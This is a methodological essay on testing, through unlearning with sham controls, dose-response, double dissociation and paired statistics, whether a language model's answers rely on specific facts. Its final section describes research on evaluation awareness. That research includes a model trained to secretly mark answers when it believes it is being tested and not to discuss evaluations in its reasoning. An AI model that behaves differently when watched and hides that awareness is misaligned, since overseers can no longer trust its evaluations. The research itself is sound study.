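The Eiffel Tower example needs at least two shams. Unlearning the year the tower opened would show whether disrupting any fact about the tower changes the EU answer. Unlearning another French landmark's city would show whether the damage comes from making French city names less likely. If the EU answer changes far more often after unlearning the tower's own city than after either sham, it probably depends on that city.

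The sham target should match the real one in the length and wording of its text and in how well the model knew the facts. Unlearning it should also do as much general damage, which changing the same number of weights doesn't guarantee. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of attention matrix in the lower layers of a small Gemma model cut its replies to about a tenth of their usual length, while disabling as many random weights had no effect on length. This shows that those matrices matter more than scattered weights, but not what they do. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends controls that reduce overall performance equally, for the same reason.

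In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three attention heads in GPT-2 and tried to identify the backup heads that take over when those three are removed. To find matched controls, they tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in lost performance, change in output and depth in the network. Removing the real set identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, while removing the matched sets gave 0.40, slightly worse than chance. An experimenter can do something similar for unlearning by saving several versions of each sham run and choosing the one whose loss on nearby text has risen as much as in the target run. The experimenter has to choose before testing the behavior, or the choice could bias the result.

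### Self-repair and the strength of the intervention

Removing something important from a model can have little effect if the rest compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

The three heads that Gong and colleagues studied help GPT-2 finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The original model favors "Mary" over "John" by 2.57. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing only the first three would therefore lead to a large underestimate of their part in the original answer.

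Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this across many heads and ordinary text. Let the direct effect $DE$ be what a head itself adds to the score of the correct next word. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta DE.$$

If an attention head adds 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Researchers found that this self-repair was usually partial and varied a lot between words, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the step that rescales activations before the output. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

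Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and their argument depends on varying the strength. They had four models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired every statement with one of the opposite truth value, and set a neuron's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

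where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the difference. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it carries the opposite information. They then measured how much other neurons contributed to the verdict at each setting.

Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, whereas a backup that switches on only when the main signal fails should stay flat and then rise. The fitted lines predicted the half-strength settings to within about 9% of each component's range. Most of these components already opposed the main neurons in the undisturbed model, and removing the signal reduced that opposition, which looks like repair. The result covers one task, and a few settings can't rule out other smooth curves, but a single deletion couldn't have distinguished reduced opposition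 from a backup switching on.

Under either explanation, a small change after unlearning doesn't show that the model relied only a little on the fact. Measuring at several unlearning strengths helps distinguish reliance from general damage. If the answers rely on the target fact, they should begin to change as the model loses access to it, while sham unlearning still has little effect. If the effects of real and sham unlearning rise together, as general damage would predict, the experiment provides no evidence of reliance.

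Plotting changed answers against the probability of the unlearned fact is better than plotting them against the number of training steps, because the same number of steps can affect one model much more than another. It also helps to mark the fact's probability in a reference model that was never taught it, where one exists. Changes that appear only far below that level probably come from over-suppression.

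### Double dissociation and the Donkey Kong transistors

Neuropsychologists try to rule out general damage with a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking but not understanding speech, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse. If only the first kind of patient existed, the explanation might be that speaking is harder than understanding, so any injury would affect it first. The second kind of patient makes that explanation unlikely.

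An unlearning version needs two facts and two behaviors. Unlearning the Eiffel Tower's city should change the answer to whether the tower is in the EU but not the answer to "Is the Eiffel Tower taller than 200 meters?", and unlearning its height should do the opposite. If both results hold, they can't be explained by one question being more fragile in general. This takes little extra work because unlearning each fact serves as the sham control for unlearning the other.

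A double dissociation doesn't prove that two behaviors use separate mechanisms. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, challenges that inference with a case where the mechanisms for two tasks overlap almost completely. Two answers about the tower could likewise share nearly all their processing and differ only in the last fact they retrieve. Such overlap is acceptable for an unlearning probe as long as the conclusion is about which facts each answer relies on, not about separate parts of the network.

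A greater danger is that a double dissociation can appear by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued 2022), Juola and Plunkett produced apparent double dissociations in a neural network with a single mechanism, and argued that these were the extremes of normal variation. Suppose 200 unlearning runs have no real effect, and two scores vary independently from run to run. In about three runs, the first score will fall by more than two standard deviations while the second stays within one, and about three others will show the reverse. An experimenter who picked out these runs could report a double dissociation, so it is important to choose both targets in advance and repeat the runs.

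Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesion methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari game console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three games. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred are the most interesting because some stopped only one game, and a naive researcher might call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong the "Donkey Kong transistors".

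But no transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. Each helps perform a simple function, such as adding two numbers, that only one of the games uses when it starts. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed but revealed little about what they do. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation. Unlearning probes could similarly use questions that differ in only one step. "Is the tower in an EU country?" tests retrieval of the city, knowledge of its country and knowledge of the EU, while "Is France in the EU?" tests only the last.

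### Other methods, other seeds and giving the fact back

A result that appears with only one unlearning method may reflect how that method works. Agreement between NPO and RMU, which work very differently, is better evidence than agreement between two variants of gradient ascent. If two methods disagree, differences in their efficacy and in the damage they do near the target may explain why. The experimenter shouldn't report only the method with the larger effect.

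Unlearning results also depend on the seed. In Kaleem's study, three runs of NPO on Qwen3 that differed only in the seed ended with the forgotten answer 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught level. Kaleem chose the learning rate with one seed, used it for the others, and excluded any run that missed the operating point instead of retuning it. This prevents experimenters from tuning each run until it gives the result they want. They should still report how many runs they excluded, because the runs that reach the operating point may be unusual.

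The simplest way to restore the information is to put it in the prompt. If the model answers "yes" again when the prompt includes the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it can still use that fact to infer that the tower is in the EU. But almost any sentence about the tower might bring back the old answer by making the model more confident, so the experimenter should also try a prompt with an irrelevant fact about the tower. Another test is a prompt that places the tower in Cairo, which should make the model answer "no" if it uses the city. Fine-tuning can instead restore facts in the weights, and the answers that unlearning changed should then revert mainly for the restored facts.

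### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter unlearns a separate fact for each of 100 questions, always starting from the original model, and 40 answers change. For another 100 questions of the same kind and difficulty, the experimenter unlearns irrelevant facts with equal damage, and 15 answers change. The specific effect is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.061,$$

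so the 95% interval is 25 ± 12, or about 13 to 37 points. The earlier formula for damage puts the share of answers that changed through reliance slightly higher, at 25/85 or 29%, because damage would have changed some of those answers anyway.

It is usually more efficient to use the same 100 questions for both conditions, but that calculation then no longer applies, because the two results for a question aren't independent. A question on which the model was wavering may change under both. Let $t$ be the number of answers that change only after target unlearning and $s$ the number that change only after sham unlearning. Then

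$$\text{effect} = \frac{t-s}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{t+s-\frac{(t-s)^2}{n}}.$$

This error depends on how many answers change under both conditions, as well as on the totals of 40 and 15. If 12 answers change under both, then $t = 28$ and $s = 3$, and the interval is about 15 to 35 points. If none do, then $t = 40$ and $s = 15$, and the interval is about 11 to 39 points. A study with paired questions therefore has to report this overlap.

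Both intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If a single unlearned model answers all 100 questions, the experiment still has only one run. Suppose five pairs of target and sham runs with different seeds give effects of 10, 18, 25, 32 and 40 points. The average is still 25, but the 95% interval across runs is about 10 to 40.

Suppose target unlearning changes only 18 answers and the sham changes 15 in a separate group. The difference of 3 points has an interval from about −7 to 13, so the experiment can't exclude a moderate effect. If both rates were 15%, excluding an effect of more than 5 points would take about 400 questions in each group.

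Even a precise null result is informative only if the diagnostics and the positive control indicate that the model couldn't use the facts after unlearning. The result would then show that the current model needs the facts for few of its answers, apart from any it guessed correctly without them. The model might still use the facts when they are available, and it might have answered differently if it had never trained on them.

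### Alternatives to unlearning

Training a new model without the data is a better way to find out what a model learned from that data than unlearning is. It causes no unlearning damage and leaves no suppressed knowledge behind. But the new model may learn to use proxies, as in the heart-disease example, so it doesn't show what the existing model relies on. Both experiments are feasible for small models. If unlearning a fact changes an answer but leaving the fact out of training doesn't, and the shams rule out damage, the retrained model has probably found another way to reach the answer.

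Blocking activations while a model runs is closer to an unlearning probe and much easier to reverse. The experimenter can ask the same question with and without the block, and adjust the block's strength without training. However, later layers may reconstruct what the block removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Unlearning may be better when the information is spread over many layers, or when the experimenter doesn't know where to block it.

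Researchers can also strengthen a signal instead of blocking it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in several models' activations that differs between test prompts and ordinary conversations. Steering the activations toward the test side increased signs of test awareness in the replies by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Yet the signal's natural strength hardly predicted which replies would show these signs. Steering therefore shows that the signal can cause the behavior, but not that it normally does. Strong steering also made one model return empty replies, which the researchers left out of the averages. Researchers using an unlearning probe should count and report such failures separately, because the remaining answers may be an unrepresentative sample.

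A converse experiment adds knowledge to a model and tests whether a behavior appears. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026). That study suggests that models that learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them, even without mentioning that they are being tested.

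Donnelly and colleagues used the same approach to create a new behavior. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional series of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The model began to add the sign itself. Further training then taught it not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning and rewarded it for using the sign correctly. After that, when the prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, it added the sign to 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, it added the sign to 94%. Because the further training rewarded correct use of the sign, the documents alone may not account for these rates.

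A practical advantage of adding knowledge is that the model from before the training already serves as the never-taught reference. The sham can use documents of the same length and style about an irrelevant topic. But the experiment shows only that the knowledge is enough to produce the behavior in that model, and another model could behave the same way for a different reason.

An experimenter could combine the two approaches by teaching a model an invented fact, checking that a dependent behavior appears, unlearning the fact, and checking that the behavior disappears while the sham leaves it in place. This would test the unlearning method on a case of reliance that the experimenter created. Success would be weaker support for using the method on pretrained facts, which are often harder to remove, but a method that fails this test is unlikely to give trustworthy results on them.
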